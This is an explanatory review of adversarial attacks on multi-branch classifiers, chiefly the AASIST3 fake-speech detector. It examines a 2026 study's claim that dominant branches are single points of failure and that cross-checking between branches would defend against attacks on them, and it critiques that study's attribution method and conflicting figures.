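# Training the branches of a classifier to check one another: can it stop attacks on a dominant branch?

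## Background: classifiers with several branches, and attacks on them

A multi-branch classifier is a neural network that processes an input through several parallel parts, called branches, and merges their outputs into one decision. Designers use several branches so that different branches can pick up different evidence. In a fake-speech detector, for instance, one branch might respond to unnatural timbre and another to unnatural timing. Using several branches can also add some redundancy, because one branch may pick up evidence that another misses.

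That redundancy may fail against a deliberate attack. In *Interpreting Multi-Branch Anti-Spoofing Architectures*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) examined the fake-speech detector AASIST3 and concluded that an attack optimised against the branches the detector relies on most would probably get past the whole system. As a defence, they proposed a network whose branches check one another, but they did not build it or run the attack. Evidence for either has to come from experiments on related systems.

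### Merging the branches

Fusion is the step that merges the branches' outputs. Suppose four branches score how fake a recording is, from 0 to 1, and return 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. Averaging gives 0.35, and taking the maximum gives 0.9. Majority voting with a threshold of 0.5 labels the recording genuine, by three votes to one. Gating adds a small trained network that sets the branches' weights for each input. With a weight of 0.7 on the first branch and 0.1 on each of the others, the result is 0.68. Concatenation joins the outputs, which are usually long vectors rather than single scores, and a later trained layer weights them.

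So the same four scores can lead to a verdict of "fake" or "genuine" depending on the rule, which also determines what a forger has to do. If the rule takes the maximum, one mistaken branch is enough to cause a false alarm, but a forger has to lower all four scores to get through. With gating, a forger gains most by lowering the score of the branch with the largest weight.

The effect of an attack also depends on what the branches share. In some classifiers, each branch has its own input. A video classifier, for example, may have one branch for the picture and one for the sound. An attacker can then alter the picture and leave the sound unchanged, so it is physically possible to attack one branch alone. Other classifiers have a single input and a shared encoder, the early layers that turn raw data into features for all the branches. Any change to the input can then reach every branch. The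 attacker can look for a change that mostly damages one branch, but cannot keep it out of the others. In an ensemble, the members are separate networks that share no weights. They may all receive the altered input, but a weakness in one need not exist in another. A result for one of these arrangements does not apply to the others without further argument.

Ge, Tak and colleagues (2022), in *On The Potential of Jointly-Optimised Solutions to Spoofing Attack Detection*, combined a fake-speech detector with a separate network that verifies who is speaking by using a reference recording of the real speaker. Such a system can combine the two networks' decisions, accepting a voice only if both accept it, or combine their scores or internal features. Ge and colleagues combined features, then compared training the networks separately with training them jointly. They measured the equal error rate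 (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Joint training cut the EER on fake speech from 1.12% to 0.75%, but the EER on telling real speakers apart rose from 1.38% to 2.44%. The researchers suspected overfitting, since the joint training data held only 20 speakers.

### AASIST and AASIST3

The running example is a shared-encoder detector from *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021). It takes in about four seconds of raw sound, or 64,600 samples, and its encoder turns them into a map of features over frequency and time. The network derives two graphs from this map, one spectral and one temporal. Each graph is a set of vectors, called nodes, all connected with one another. An attention layer updates each node from the others using learned weights, and a pooling layer keeps the highest-scoring nodes and drops the rest.

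Two parallel branches follow. Each takes in both graphs, plus an extra "stack" node that gathers a summary, and applies two more rounds of attention and pooling. An element-wise maximum then merges the branches by keeping the larger number at each position in their outputs. Jung and colleagues wanted the branches to learn different groups of artefacts and the merge to keep the strongest traces. Removing this two-branch stage raised the EER from 1.13% to 1.35%, averaged over three training runs.

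A maximum lets one strong activation through. If the branches hold 0.2 and 3.0 at some position, the output is 3.0, and it would be the same if the 0.2 were 2.9. In *Towards Scalable AASIST*, an earlier paper from an overlapping team, Viakhirev, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) object that this discards useful evidence and that the training signal reaches only the branch with the larger value at each position. They replaced the maximum with a trained attention layer, and the EER fell from 8.43% to 7.93% on ASVspoof 5, a newer benchmark. This half-point drop is weak evidence of an improvement, because they report no repeated runs and Jung and colleagues saw an earlier detector's EER range from 1.19% to 2.06% when only the random seed changed.

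Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2024), in *AASIST3*, widened the design to four branches and replaced AASIST's ordinary weights with small learned curves, known as Kolmogorov–Arnold layers. After the branches, the network takes the maximum and the mean over the graphs' nodes, concatenates these with "the maximum Stack node", and passes the result to a final layer that computes the verdict. The paper gives no formula for merging the branches before that point, but two hints favour an element-wise maximum, as in AASIST. Each branch has a single stack node, so a "maximum" stack node makes most sense as a maximum across branches. The team also tried and dropped a variant that used the minimum "instead of the maximum to form branches".

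If that reading is right, one strong activation from one branch can reach the last layer of AASIST3, but it does not necessarily determine the classification. The last layer also receives averages, which a single strong node changes little, and its learned weights determine how much each activation affects the output and in which direction. A large activation may well shift the output towards "genuine".

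Viakhirev and colleagues (2026) divide AASIST3 into six blocks: the branches B0 to B3 and two global attention modules, GAT-S for frequency and GAT-T for time. Based on the published architecture, these two modules appear to be the attention layers that prepare the spectral and temporal graphs. That would place them before the four branches, so a disturbance in GAT-S could spread to all four.

The encoder processes the audio before the branches do, and current systems owe much of their accuracy to it. *SpAArSIST* (Firc, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) describes AASIST as one of the most widely adopted modules of its type, and compares it with a plain average of the encoder's output. Both were tested with XLS-R, a large speech encoder with 300 million parameters. The plain average had an EER of 4.72% on ASVspoof 5, against 4.49% with AASIST, and did slightly better than AASIST on In-the-Wild,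 a dataset unlike the training data (4.29% against 4.64%). With an encoder that strong, the branches add little accuracy, and an attacker might do better to target the encoder than any branch.

AASIST3 also exists in more than one version. For the 2024 challenge, Borodin and colleagues averaged the predictions of several models, so their main scores are for an ensemble of multi-branch networks. The 2026 study links to a public release. On Hugging Face's *AASIST3* page, the developers warn that this release's weights differ from those used for the AASIST3 paper's results. The same page lists an EER of 9.44% on the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark and marks the model as outdated.

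### Adversarial attacks in a small example

An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, computed to make a particular classifier err. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition, in which the attacker starts from an input $x$ with true label $y$ and looks for an $x'$ at a small distance $\|x'-x\|$ that the classifier $f$ gets wrong, so that $f(x') \neq y$.

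A linear classifier is enough to show why such changes exist. Suppose branch A multiplies four numbers from a recording by the weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and adds up the results, with a positive total meaning "fake". A fake recording with the values (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5) scores 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the branch correctly labels it fake. An attacker who can change each number by at most 0.1 lowers the score most by moving every number against the sign of its weight, to (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6). The score drops by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8, to −0.3, and the fake passes as genuine. Only two of the sixteen ways to move all four numbers up or down by 0.1 reverse the verdict, so random noise of the same size would usually fail.

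The allowance of 0.1 is the perturbation size, written $\epsilon$. For weights $w_i$, a computed change can shift the score by as much as $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which grows with the number of inputs. Random changes to the inputs mostly cancel one another, so their effect grows only with the square root of that number. With 64,600 inputs of equal weight, the computed change moves the score about 254 times as far as a typical random one.

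Near any given input, a neural network is approximately linear, and its gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input value, acts as the weights. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, takes a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, clips the result to stay within $\epsilon$ of the original input, recomputes the gradient and repeats, perhaps a thousand times. It assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights.

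Next add branch B, which reads the same four numbers with the weights (3, 2, −1, −2).

| Recording | Branch A | Branch B | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fake | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| One step of 0.1 against A | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Five steps of 0.02, each against the higher-scoring branch | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

An attack transfers if it is computed against one branch or model and also succeeds against another. The attack on A does not transfer, because B's score falls but B still classifies the input as fake. The average of the scores still turns negative, because A's score drops too far for B's to offset. The maximum stays positive under this attack, but an attacker who knows about both branches can attack them in turn and bring both scores below zero without exceeding the limit of 0.1.

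Robust accuracy is the percentage of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. A better attack can only lower it, so a high figure may mean that the testers used a weak attack. The best-known way to raise it is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs and recomputes them as the model learns. This method also depends on the attack used. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, which they attribute to training attacks that do not reliably find the model's errors.

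### Spoofing attacks

In speech research, a spoofing attack is synthetic or converted speech meant to pass as a real speaker. The ASVspoof 2019 benchmark has six speech-generating algorithms in its training data and thirteen, numbered A07 to A19, in its test data. These algorithms imitate human voices, but nobody optimised them against the detector under test. Jung and colleagues report that the AASIST detector has an equal error rate (EER) of 0.00% on A09 and 3.40% on A18, the hardest of the thirteen, where random guessing would give 50%. An EER of 3.40% means that, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector accepts 3.4% of the A18 fakes and rejects 3.4% of the genuine recordings.

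These numbers are weak evidence about adversarial attacks. Branch A in the example above would score perfectly on a benchmark of recordings like the original fake, yet a change of 0.1 makes it misclassify that fake. The 2026 study measured EER on the same thirteen algorithms but drew a conclusion about an attack computed against particular branches. That conclusion may be correct, but it needs evidence that spoofing benchmarks do not provide.

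### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

An adaptive attack is an adversarial attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, like the one in the last row of the table. Defences that look strong against ready-made attacks often fail against adaptive ones. Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defences they took from leading machine-learning conferences, using only known techniques, although the designers of nearly all of them had already tested them against adaptive attacks. Complex defences often depended on one or two components, and attacking those was enough.

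A common reason for false confidence in a defence is gradient masking, which hides the direction in which the model is weak without removing the weakness. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, did this on purpose. It keeps the *k* largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change in the input changes which values are kept and makes the prediction jump. The gradient is then almost useless to an attacker, but the inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker can find them by replacing the component that causes the jumps with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or by using a method that needs only the model's outputs.

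The maximum in the two-branch example masks the gradient in a milder way. A has the higher score at the start, so the gradient of the maximum is A's gradient and contains no information about B. An attack that takes one full step along this gradient fails, as the middle row of the table shows, and a tester who stopped there would call the detector robust. AASIST makes similar hard selections when it takes the maximum between its branches and when its pooling layers discard low-scoring nodes. A network like this may still be weak even if a quick attack fails, and so may a classifier with a cross-checking rule that abruptly switches a branch off.

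## The study that proposed cross-checking between branches

Viakhirev and colleagues published their study of AASIST3 in the journal *Mathematics* in January 2026. They asked whether the network's four branches duplicate one another or specialise in different kinds of fake speech, and whether this explains why the detector catches some fakes easily and misses others. They recorded the network's internal activity on the thirteen spoofing methods in the ASVspoof 2019 test set and trained a second classifier on these records.

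### How the researchers divided the credit

The records are activations, the numbers that a layer outputs, from 14 components of AASIST3. Twelve of these are the early attention layer, late attention layer and pooling layer in each of the four branches, B0 to B3. The other two are the global attention modules GAT-S and GAT-T.

For each audio clip, the activations of a component form a matrix $A$ with one row per feature and one column for each of $N$ positions. The researchers subtracted each feature's mean to get $\bar{A}$ and computed the covariance matrix

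$$C = \frac{1}{N-1}\,\bar{A}\bar{A}^{T},$$

whose entries measure how strongly each pair of features varies together. They then kept its ten largest eigenvalues, which give the variance along the ten directions in which the activations vary most. Take a component with only two features and the covariance matrix $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$. Its eigenvalues are 4 and 2, because the activations vary twice as much in the direction where both features rise together as in the direction where one rises and the other falls.

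Eigenvalues are compact and statistically stable, but they omit a lot of information. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ also has the eigenvalues 4 and 2, although its two features vary independently. Subtracting the means also removes the average activations, even though AASIST3's last layer receives averages. The team chose eigenvalues partly because research links adversarial changes to eigenvalues near zero, but it discarded those eigenvalues.

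Viakhirev and colleagues took ten eigenvalues from each of 14 components, which gave 140 numbers per clip. They trained CatBoost to predict from these numbers which of the thirteen spoofing methods produced the clip. CatBoost builds decision trees one after another, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Using ten eigenvalues per component preserved about 98% of the best accuracy the team reached with any number of eigenvalues.

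To find out which components CatBoost relied on, they computed SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where the Shapley value splits a team's winnings among its players. One compares the output with and without input $i$, for every combination $S$ of the other inputs, and takes a weighted average of the differences:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

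Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when it has only the inputs in $S$. Suppose a model outputs 0.1 with no inputs, 0.5 with input P alone, 0.3 with input Q alone and 0.9 with both. Adding P raises the output by 0.4 if P comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, so P's SHAP value is the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.3 for Q, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.8.

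Ge, Patino and colleagues had already applied SHAP values directly to spoofing detectors in *Explaining deep learning models for spoofing and deepfake detection*. The 2026 study applied them to CatBoost, so its SHAP values measure contributions to CatBoost's predictions, not AASIST3's.

The next step turns the SHAP values into a confidence score for each branch $b$:

$$C_b=\frac{\bigl|\sum_{i\in b}\operatorname{mean}(\phi_i)\bigr|}{1+\operatorname{std}_{i\in b}(\operatorname{mean}(\phi_i))}$$

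The numerator is the total credit of the branch's components, and the denominator grows when their credits differ. If the three components have mean SHAP values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the total is 2.4, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the score is 2.4 / 1.2 = 2.0. With values of 2.0, 0.4 and 0.0 the total is still 2.4, but the standard deviation is 1.06 and the score drops to 1.17. Finally, a softmax converts the scores of the six blocks, meaning the four branches and the two attention modules, into contribution shares that add up to 100%:

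$$S_c=\frac{e^{C_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6}e^{C_j}}$$

Viakhirev and colleagues call the denominator of the confidence score a regularization term, which is easy to confuse with the training method they later recommend. The score is an analysis tool applied after training, and it changes neither AASIST3's weights nor its classifications. It penalises disagreement among the layers within a single branch, so two branches could give opposite results and both have a high score.

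The team also tried a quadratic penalty, an exponential penalty and no penalty. These changes barely affected the branch rankings, with Kendall correlations between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical ranking. But all four versions start from the same SHAP values, so this check could not reveal a problem with those values.

### Four patterns of behaviour

The researchers sorted the spoofing methods by EER, with a cutoff at 1%, and by the largest contribution share, with a cutoff at 20%. They called a low EER with one large share "effective specialisation" and a low EER with even shares "effective consensus". They called a higher EER with even shares "ineffective consensus", and an EER above about 10% with one large share "flawed specialisation".

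Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, describe how each method produces its speech. Five of them illustrate the patterns:

| Method | How it produces speech | EER | Largest share | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A09 | Text-to-speech designed for mobile devices | 0.05% | B2, 22.9% | Effective specialisation |
| A16 | Text-to-speech that joins pieces of recorded speech | 0.74% | B2, 19.8% | Effective consensus |
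| A08 | Text-to-speech with a fast neural waveform generator | 3.13% | B1, 20.2% | Ineffective consensus |
| A17 | Neural voice conversion that filters a human recording | 14.27% | B1, 23.9% | Flawed specialisation |
| A18 | Voice conversion built from a speaker-verification system | 28.61% | B1, 24.2% | Flawed specialisation |

The team believes that B2 specializes in A09, while all parts of the network contribute evidence on A16, so a noisy signal from one branch does little harm there. No branch produces a strong signal on A08. On A17 and A18, the network relies on one branch that is wrong, which the researchers consider their most important finding.

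Some of these results may have a simpler explanation in how the fakes were made. A16 uses the same algorithm as A04, which is in the benchmark's training data, so the branches may agree on A16 because training covered it. A17 and A18 start from a human recording and modify it, which preserves much of the real signal. A19 does this too, but its algorithm is in the training data, and its EER is only 0.97%. AASIST3 may do badly on A17 and A18 because none of its branches learned to recognise unfamiliar fakes of this kind, so none could correct another.

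Across the thirteen methods, Viakhirev and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.537 and a Spearman correlation of 0.077 between the largest share and the EER. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their ranks. With thirteen points, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.55 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Recalculating both from the shares in the study's main results table gives 0.43 and 0.20, and leaving out A18 alone lowers the Pearson figure to 0.33. So the study contains little evidence that errors rise with the largest share.

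Six of the largest shares lie between 19.5% and 20.5% and the other seven between 22.6% and 26.2%, so the 20% cutoff splits the lower group. Moving the cutoff into the gap between the groups gives a different pattern. The six methods with even shares all have middling EERs, from 0.67% to 3.13%, while the seven with a larger share have either very low EERs (0.40% or less) or high ones (7.91% or more). This fits the team's view that specialisation helps when the network picks the right branch and hurts when it picks the wrong one.

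It may also be an effect of the softmax, which spreads the shares further apart when all the scores rise in proportion. Scores of 1.0 and 1.2 give shares in the ratio 1:1.22, and doubling both scores makes it 1:1.49. The seven methods with the larger shares are also those where the leading block has the highest confidence score, so a large share may mean only that CatBoost recognises the method easily.

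### The argument in five premises

Viakhirev and colleagues argue that specialisation in AASIST3 creates single points of failure, components whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. They name B2 on A09 and GAT-S on A14. They expect an attack on such a block to succeed because the other branches contribute too little to compensate. In their closing section, they write more cautiously that the architecture may be susceptible to such attacks.

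In their other conclusion, about A17 and A18, the researchers blame a "lack of inter-branch regularization". They recommend that a robust system penalise a confident branch when the other three contradict it. Regularisation normally means an extra term in the training loss, but this penalty could also be a rule that the system applies when it makes a decision. The researchers do not specify which they mean, and they give no formula for either.

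To serve as a defence against adversarial attacks, cross-checking needs five premises, which the study does not list in this form:

1. The network leans on one branch.
2. An attack that turns that branch also turns the final verdict.
3. The other branches keep the right evidence during the attack.
4. Training or fusion can make that evidence prevail.
5. The defence holds against an attacker who knows about it.

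The first two premises describe the weakness, and the remedy depends on the other three. A network could rely mainly on one branch and still resist attack if that branch were hard to fool. Even where the weakness is real, the remedy would be useless if a change to the audio that fools one branch also fools the other three.

Viakhirev and colleagues tested neither the attack nor the defence, so their evidence is relevant to only two of these premises. The contribution shares are relevant to the first. The analysis of A17 and A18 is loosely relevant to the third because it concerns branches that might have corrected a mistake, but those mistakes were caused by ordinary spoofing rather than an attack on a dominant branch.

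### What the contribution shares measure

CatBoost predicts which spoofing method made a clip, while AASIST3 classifies the clip as genuine or fake, so a component can matter a lot for one task and little for the other. A branch that responded identically to all thirteen kinds of fake and never to genuine speech would be an ideal detector, but CatBoost would assign it no importance because its activations don't help distinguish A09 from A18. Another branch might respond to a quirk of A09's speech generator that has no effect on AASIST3's output, and CatBoost would assign it high importance.

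The classifier the team describes has one class for each spoofing method and none for genuine speech, so a positive SHAP total for A18 is a push towards "A18" and away from the other twelve methods. The team, however, treats a positive total as a push towards "fake".

The totals do not fit the team's account of A18, even on the team's own reading of them. All six blocks have positive totals on that method, from 1.36 for GAT-T to 2.60 for B0. On that reading, every block pushes towards the correct verdict on fakes that AASIST3 often accepts. The same is true of A17. These averages show no confidently wrong branch, and no majority of dissenting branches that could have overruled one.

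A linear classifier trained on a network's activations can also find information that the network does not use. Gavin_Lee (2026) showed this for the original AASIST in *Watching the Wrong Thing*, a project report on an online forum. A simple linear classifier trained on the activations of AASIST's spectral attention layer separated genuine from fake speech with 98.8% accuracy. Gavin_Lee then pushed the activations of genuine clips in the direction that most increased this classifier's fake score, but AASIST's average probability that the clips were genuine stayed at 0.997. Pushing the activations along the difference between the average fake and average genuine activations lowered that probability to 0.033.

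The effect was not always so stark. In six valid tests on two networks, the classifier's direction had no effect in two, and the difference between the averages had the stronger effect in all six. Similarly, CatBoost's accuracy shows that AASIST3's activations carry information about the spoofing method, but not whether AASIST3 uses that information.

### How dominant the leading branch is

An even split over six blocks would give each 16.7%. On A09, the main example of a single point of failure, B2 has 22.9% and the other three branches have 21.9%, 20.6% and 20.1%. B2 is mildly dominant at most, and these shares hardly suggest that the other three are too weak to compensate.

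Viakhirev and colleagues support that claim by stating that the other branches' shares are often below 10–15%. But in their results table, the lowest share of any branch is 15.3%, for B3 on A10, and only the two attention modules fall below 15%.

In the study's favour, the softmax compresses the shares. Even if B2 had all the credit on A09, with its score of 2.30 and zero for every other block, its share would be only 67%. But B2's share is almost the same as the published one when calculated directly, without the softmax. It has 3.35 of the 14.49 units of SHAP credit on A09, or 23.1%.

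A small share of the credit also would not prove that a branch is unable to compensate. If two branches carry the same evidence, CatBoost's trees may use both and split the credit, or use mostly one and give the other almost none, even though it holds the same evidence. Only an intervention, such as attacking or removing the leading branch, can show whether the others could take over.

### Conflicting figures

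The study often reports different values for the same quantity in its results table, its text and its heat map comparing the penalties. The heat map values below come from the version with the penalty that the team adopted.

| Method | Results table | Heat map | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A09 | B2, 22.9% | B2, 31.2% | B2, 25.5% |
| A10 | B2, 22.8% | B2, 24.4% | GAT-T, 25.5% |
| A14 | B2, 26.2% | B2, 22.6% | GAT-S, 22.1% |
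| A17 | B1, 23.9% | B1, 21.3% | B1, 20.9% |
| A18 | B1, 24.2% | B0, 24.4% | B0, 25.0% |

The results table and the heat map show the same leading block for only six of the thirteen methods. Sampling error cannot explain the mismatches, because the benchmark has an average of 4,914 clips per spoofing method and the margins of error in the results table are around 0.1 percentage points.

The confidence scores also conflict. A09 scores 2.30 in the table and 1.56 in the text, and A08 scores 1.22 in the table and 0.33 in the text. The text describes A08 as a case of consensus, while the table labels it "ineffective specialization", which is not one of the four categories the study defines.

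The researchers most likely ran the analysis more than once and mixed the results. They report an average share of 23.81% for flawed specialisation, which matches the average of the figures given in the text for A10, A17 and A18. The published correlations probably come from the same set of figures, which would explain why they can't be reproduced from the results table.

Some published shares also do not follow from the formula. GAT-S is a single component, so it has no internal disagreement and should get no penalty. Its score on A14 should therefore equal its credit of 1.63, slightly above B0's score of 1.52. But its published share is 12.0%, while B0's is 18.5%. The team may have calculated the standard deviation over something other than components, perhaps over each component's ten eigenvalues.

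These conflicts weaken the first premise more than any single figure does. If the leading block on A18 changes between versions of the analysis, the method has not reliably identified a branch to attack or protect.

### Which network the findings describe

Viakhirev and colleagues caution that their method finds correlations between activation patterns and performance and does not establish what causes AASIST3's decisions. They add that the same architecture could show different patterns after different training. Gavin_Lee's audit supports this, since two networks with the same AASIST back end differed in whether their verdicts depended more on the spectral or the temporal side.

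It is also unclear which version of AASIST3 they analysed. They describe an encoder based on RawNet2, an earlier spoofing detector, but the public release they link to uses Wav2Vec2, a large encoder pretrained on unlabelled speech, according to the developers' Hugging Face page for AASIST3.

Whichever version it was, it performed poorly on the hardest fakes. Its EER on A18 was 28.6%, more than eight times the 3.40% that Jung and colleagues report for the original AASIST. So A18's recordings contain evidence that a network can find without cross-checking between branches. The failure on A18 may have more to do with how this AASIST3 was trained than with a flaw common to multi-branch detectors.

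### Keeping only the dominant branch

In one experiment on the three spoofing methods with the highest EERs, the researchers kept the AASIST3 branch they considered dominant, set all other activations to zero and measured the EER again.

| Method | Branch kept | EER of the full network | EER with one branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | B2 | 17.31% | 67.55% |
| A17 | B1 | 14.26% | 66.81% |
| A18 | B0 | 28.63% | 63.34% |

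Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that a dominant branch is not a complete detector on its own, and that their shares describe relative reliance within the full network. That is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the first premise. If the decision depended mainly on one branch, keeping only that branch should have preserved much of the network's accuracy.

The EERs are also strangely high, well above the 50% of random guessing. At an EER of 67%, the network tends to score fakes as more genuine than real speech, and reversing its scores would lower the EER to 33%. So the remaining branch still affects the output systematically, but the last layer maps its signal to the wrong class.

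The zeros themselves may be the cause. *AASIST3* describes training with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, so the network was trained with some values missing, but never with three whole branches silent. Zero is also not a neutral value if the network merges its branches by taking the maximum. Wherever the remaining branch outputs a negative number, such as −1.5, the zeros from the silent branches are larger and replace it. The last layer then receives a combination of values that never occurred in training, so its errors are weak evidence of how it uses the branch in normal operation.

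Two further choices limit the experiment. The researchers kept B0 for A18, although their results table ranks B1 first, so the A18 row may not concern the dominant branch. They also tested only methods on which AASIST3 already does badly, but their claim about single points of failure concerns A09 and A14, on which it does very well.

The converse test would bear more directly on the claim that the network depends on B2. It would disable only B2, for instance by replacing its output with an average over many recordings, and measure the EER on A09 again. A large rise from 0.05% would support the claim. If the EER hardly changed, the other branches could evidently do without B2, although a branch under attack can do more damage than a disabled one by sending a strong false signal to the last layer. Viakhirev and colleagues did not run this test on any branch.

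## What it means for one branch to dominate

A branch can dominate a classifier in at least four senses. It gets the most credit if an attribution method such as SHAP assigns it the largest share of the output. It is necessary if the classifier fails without it, and sufficient if it classifies correctly on its own. It is sensitive if a small change aimed at it reverses the final classification. Only sensitivity directly concerns attacks, and a branch can dominate in the other three senses without being sensitive.

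### Why the four senses come apart

Suppose a detector adds up the scores of branches A and B and labels a recording fake if the total is above a threshold. On one fake recording, A scores 3 and B scores 1. Measured from a baseline of zero, their SHAP values are also 3 and 1, so A has 75% of the credit whatever the threshold. Whether A is necessary or sufficient depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Total without A | Total with A alone | Role of A |
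|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (fake) | 3 (fake) | Sufficient but not necessary |
| 2 | 1 (genuine) | 3 (fake) | Necessary and sufficient |
| 3.5 | 1 (genuine) | 3 (genuine) | Necessary but not sufficient |

When the threshold is 2, A leads in all three senses, but B is the weak point if an attacker can lower A's score by at most 1 and B's by at most 3. An attack on A can only lower the total from 4 to 3, so the detector still catches the fake, while an attack on B can lower it to 1, and the fake passes. B has only a quarter of the credit, and the detector works without it because removing B lowers the total by just 1 point. An attack can lower the total by 3 points because it can turn B's score from 1 to −2.

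The contribution shares in the AASIST3 study measure how much of the decision is credited to each branch, and the experiment that kept a single branch tested whether that branch was sufficient on its own. Neither measures how easily an attack on B2 would reverse the decision.

Whether a branch counts as necessary also depends on how the tester removes it. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) lists a masking token, a stream of zeros and a learned placeholder as ways to represent a missing input, and a network may work with one of these and fail with another. A network may also fail without a branch because it never learned to use the evidence in the other branches, even if that evidence was sufficient.

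### How large an attack two branches can withstand

*Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) derives a minimum size for any successful attack on a classifier with two branches. Each branch has an encoder that turns its own input, such as the sound or the picture of a video, into features. A linear final layer combines both sets of features into a score for each class.

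Take the correct class and its closest rival. Three quantities describe each branch $m$:

- The margin $\zeta^{(m)}$ is the distance of the branch's features from its own boundary between the two classes. It is positive on the correct side.
- The integration factor $c^{(m)}$ is the weight of that margin in the final decision.
- The Lipschitz constant $\tau^{(m)}$ is the most that the margin can change per unit of change in the branch's input.

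The correct class leads its rival by $c^{(1)}\zeta^{(1)}+c^{(2)}\zeta^{(2)}+\beta$, where $\beta$ is a constant that does not depend on the input. An attack succeeds once it brings this lead down to zero. Changes of size $d_1$ and $d_2$ to the two inputs can lower the lead by at most $c^{(1)}\tau^{(1)}d_1+c^{(2)}\tau^{(2)}d_2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is no larger than the total size of the attack, $\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2}$, multiplied by $\sqrt{(c^{(1)}\tau^{(1)})^2+(c^{(2)}\tau^{(2)})^2}$. A successful attack on both inputs must therefore have a size of at least

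$$\frac{c^{(1)}\zeta^{(1)}+c^{(2)}\zeta^{(2)}+\beta}{\sqrt{(c^{(1)}\tau^{(1)})^2+(c^{(2)}\tau^{(2)})^2}}.$$

For an attack on the first input alone, the numerator stays the same and the denominator shrinks to $c^{(1)}\tau^{(1)}$.

With both margins equal to 1 and no bias, the lead is 4 in each of these cases:

| Weights $c$ | Constants $\tau$ | Attack on first branch | Attack on second branch | Attack on both |
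|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.26 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 and 1 | 1/3 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.83 |

The first row shows why a dominant branch is a concern. To win through the heavy branch, an attacker may need a change only a third as large as through the light one. Equalizing the weights removes that difference. In the last row, the heavy branch still supplies three quarters of the lead, but the attacker gains no advantage by targeting it. Dominance by a robust branch is harmless, and here it protects better than equal weights do.

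Yang and colleagues therefore use the product $c^{(m)}\tau^{(m)}$ to indicate how vulnerable a branch is. They argue that training tends to give the most weight to the branch that best separates the classes, even if that branch is easy to disturb.

Evening out the weights before the second branch has learned much can also lower the bound for a joint attack. Suppose the margins are 1 and 0.2, with both constants $\tau$ back at 1. Moving from weights of 3 and 1 to weights of 2 and 2 raises the bound for an attack on the first branch from 1.07 to 1.2. But the lead falls from 3.2 to 2.4, and the bound for a joint attack drops from 1.01 to 0.85.

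These guarantees give a minimum size for a successful attack, but a larger attack may still fail. They also assume that an attacker can change one branch's input without changing the other's. AASIST3's branches share one recording, so the single-branch figures do not apply to it.

### Dominance in trained networks

Yang and colleagues trained a two-branch network on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of short videos of human actions, and used projected gradient descent to attack either the sound or the picture. The network classified 64.3% of unaltered videos correctly. An attack on the sound cut this to 11.0%, while an attack of the same size on the picture cut it only to 61.6%. Accuracy also fell to 23.0% when the sound was removed, compared with 48.0% when the picture was removed. The sound branch therefore dominated this network, and attacking it usually made a correct classification wrong.

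Which branch dominates depends on the network as well as the data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, also used Kinetics-Sounds, but with different encoders. Their network relied mainly on the picture, and hiding parts of it lowered accuracy by 12.3 points more than hiding the same fraction of the sound.

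Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five models for self-driving cars that combine a camera with radar (*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*). Disturbing the camera badly degraded object detection and depth estimation, while disturbing the radar had smaller effects. The researchers attribute this to the models' strong dependence on camera features and to the filtering the models apply to radar data. However, the camera attacks were blurring and lens distortion that had not been optimised against the models, and there is no common scale for comparing a blurred image with altered radar points.

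The branch that a network uses most may not be the easiest to attack. *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2022) finds that language is the dominant input for judging a speaker's sentiment. But *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that its model was most vulnerable to attacks on the video in CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment dataset with text, sound and video. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models. A network may also have several weak points, since *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) reports that a worst-case attack on any single input sharply reduces accuracy.

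There is good evidence that, in networks with separate inputs, one branch can dominate and attacking it can reverse the classification. Finding out whether a given branch is such a weak point requires attacking it.

### Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training

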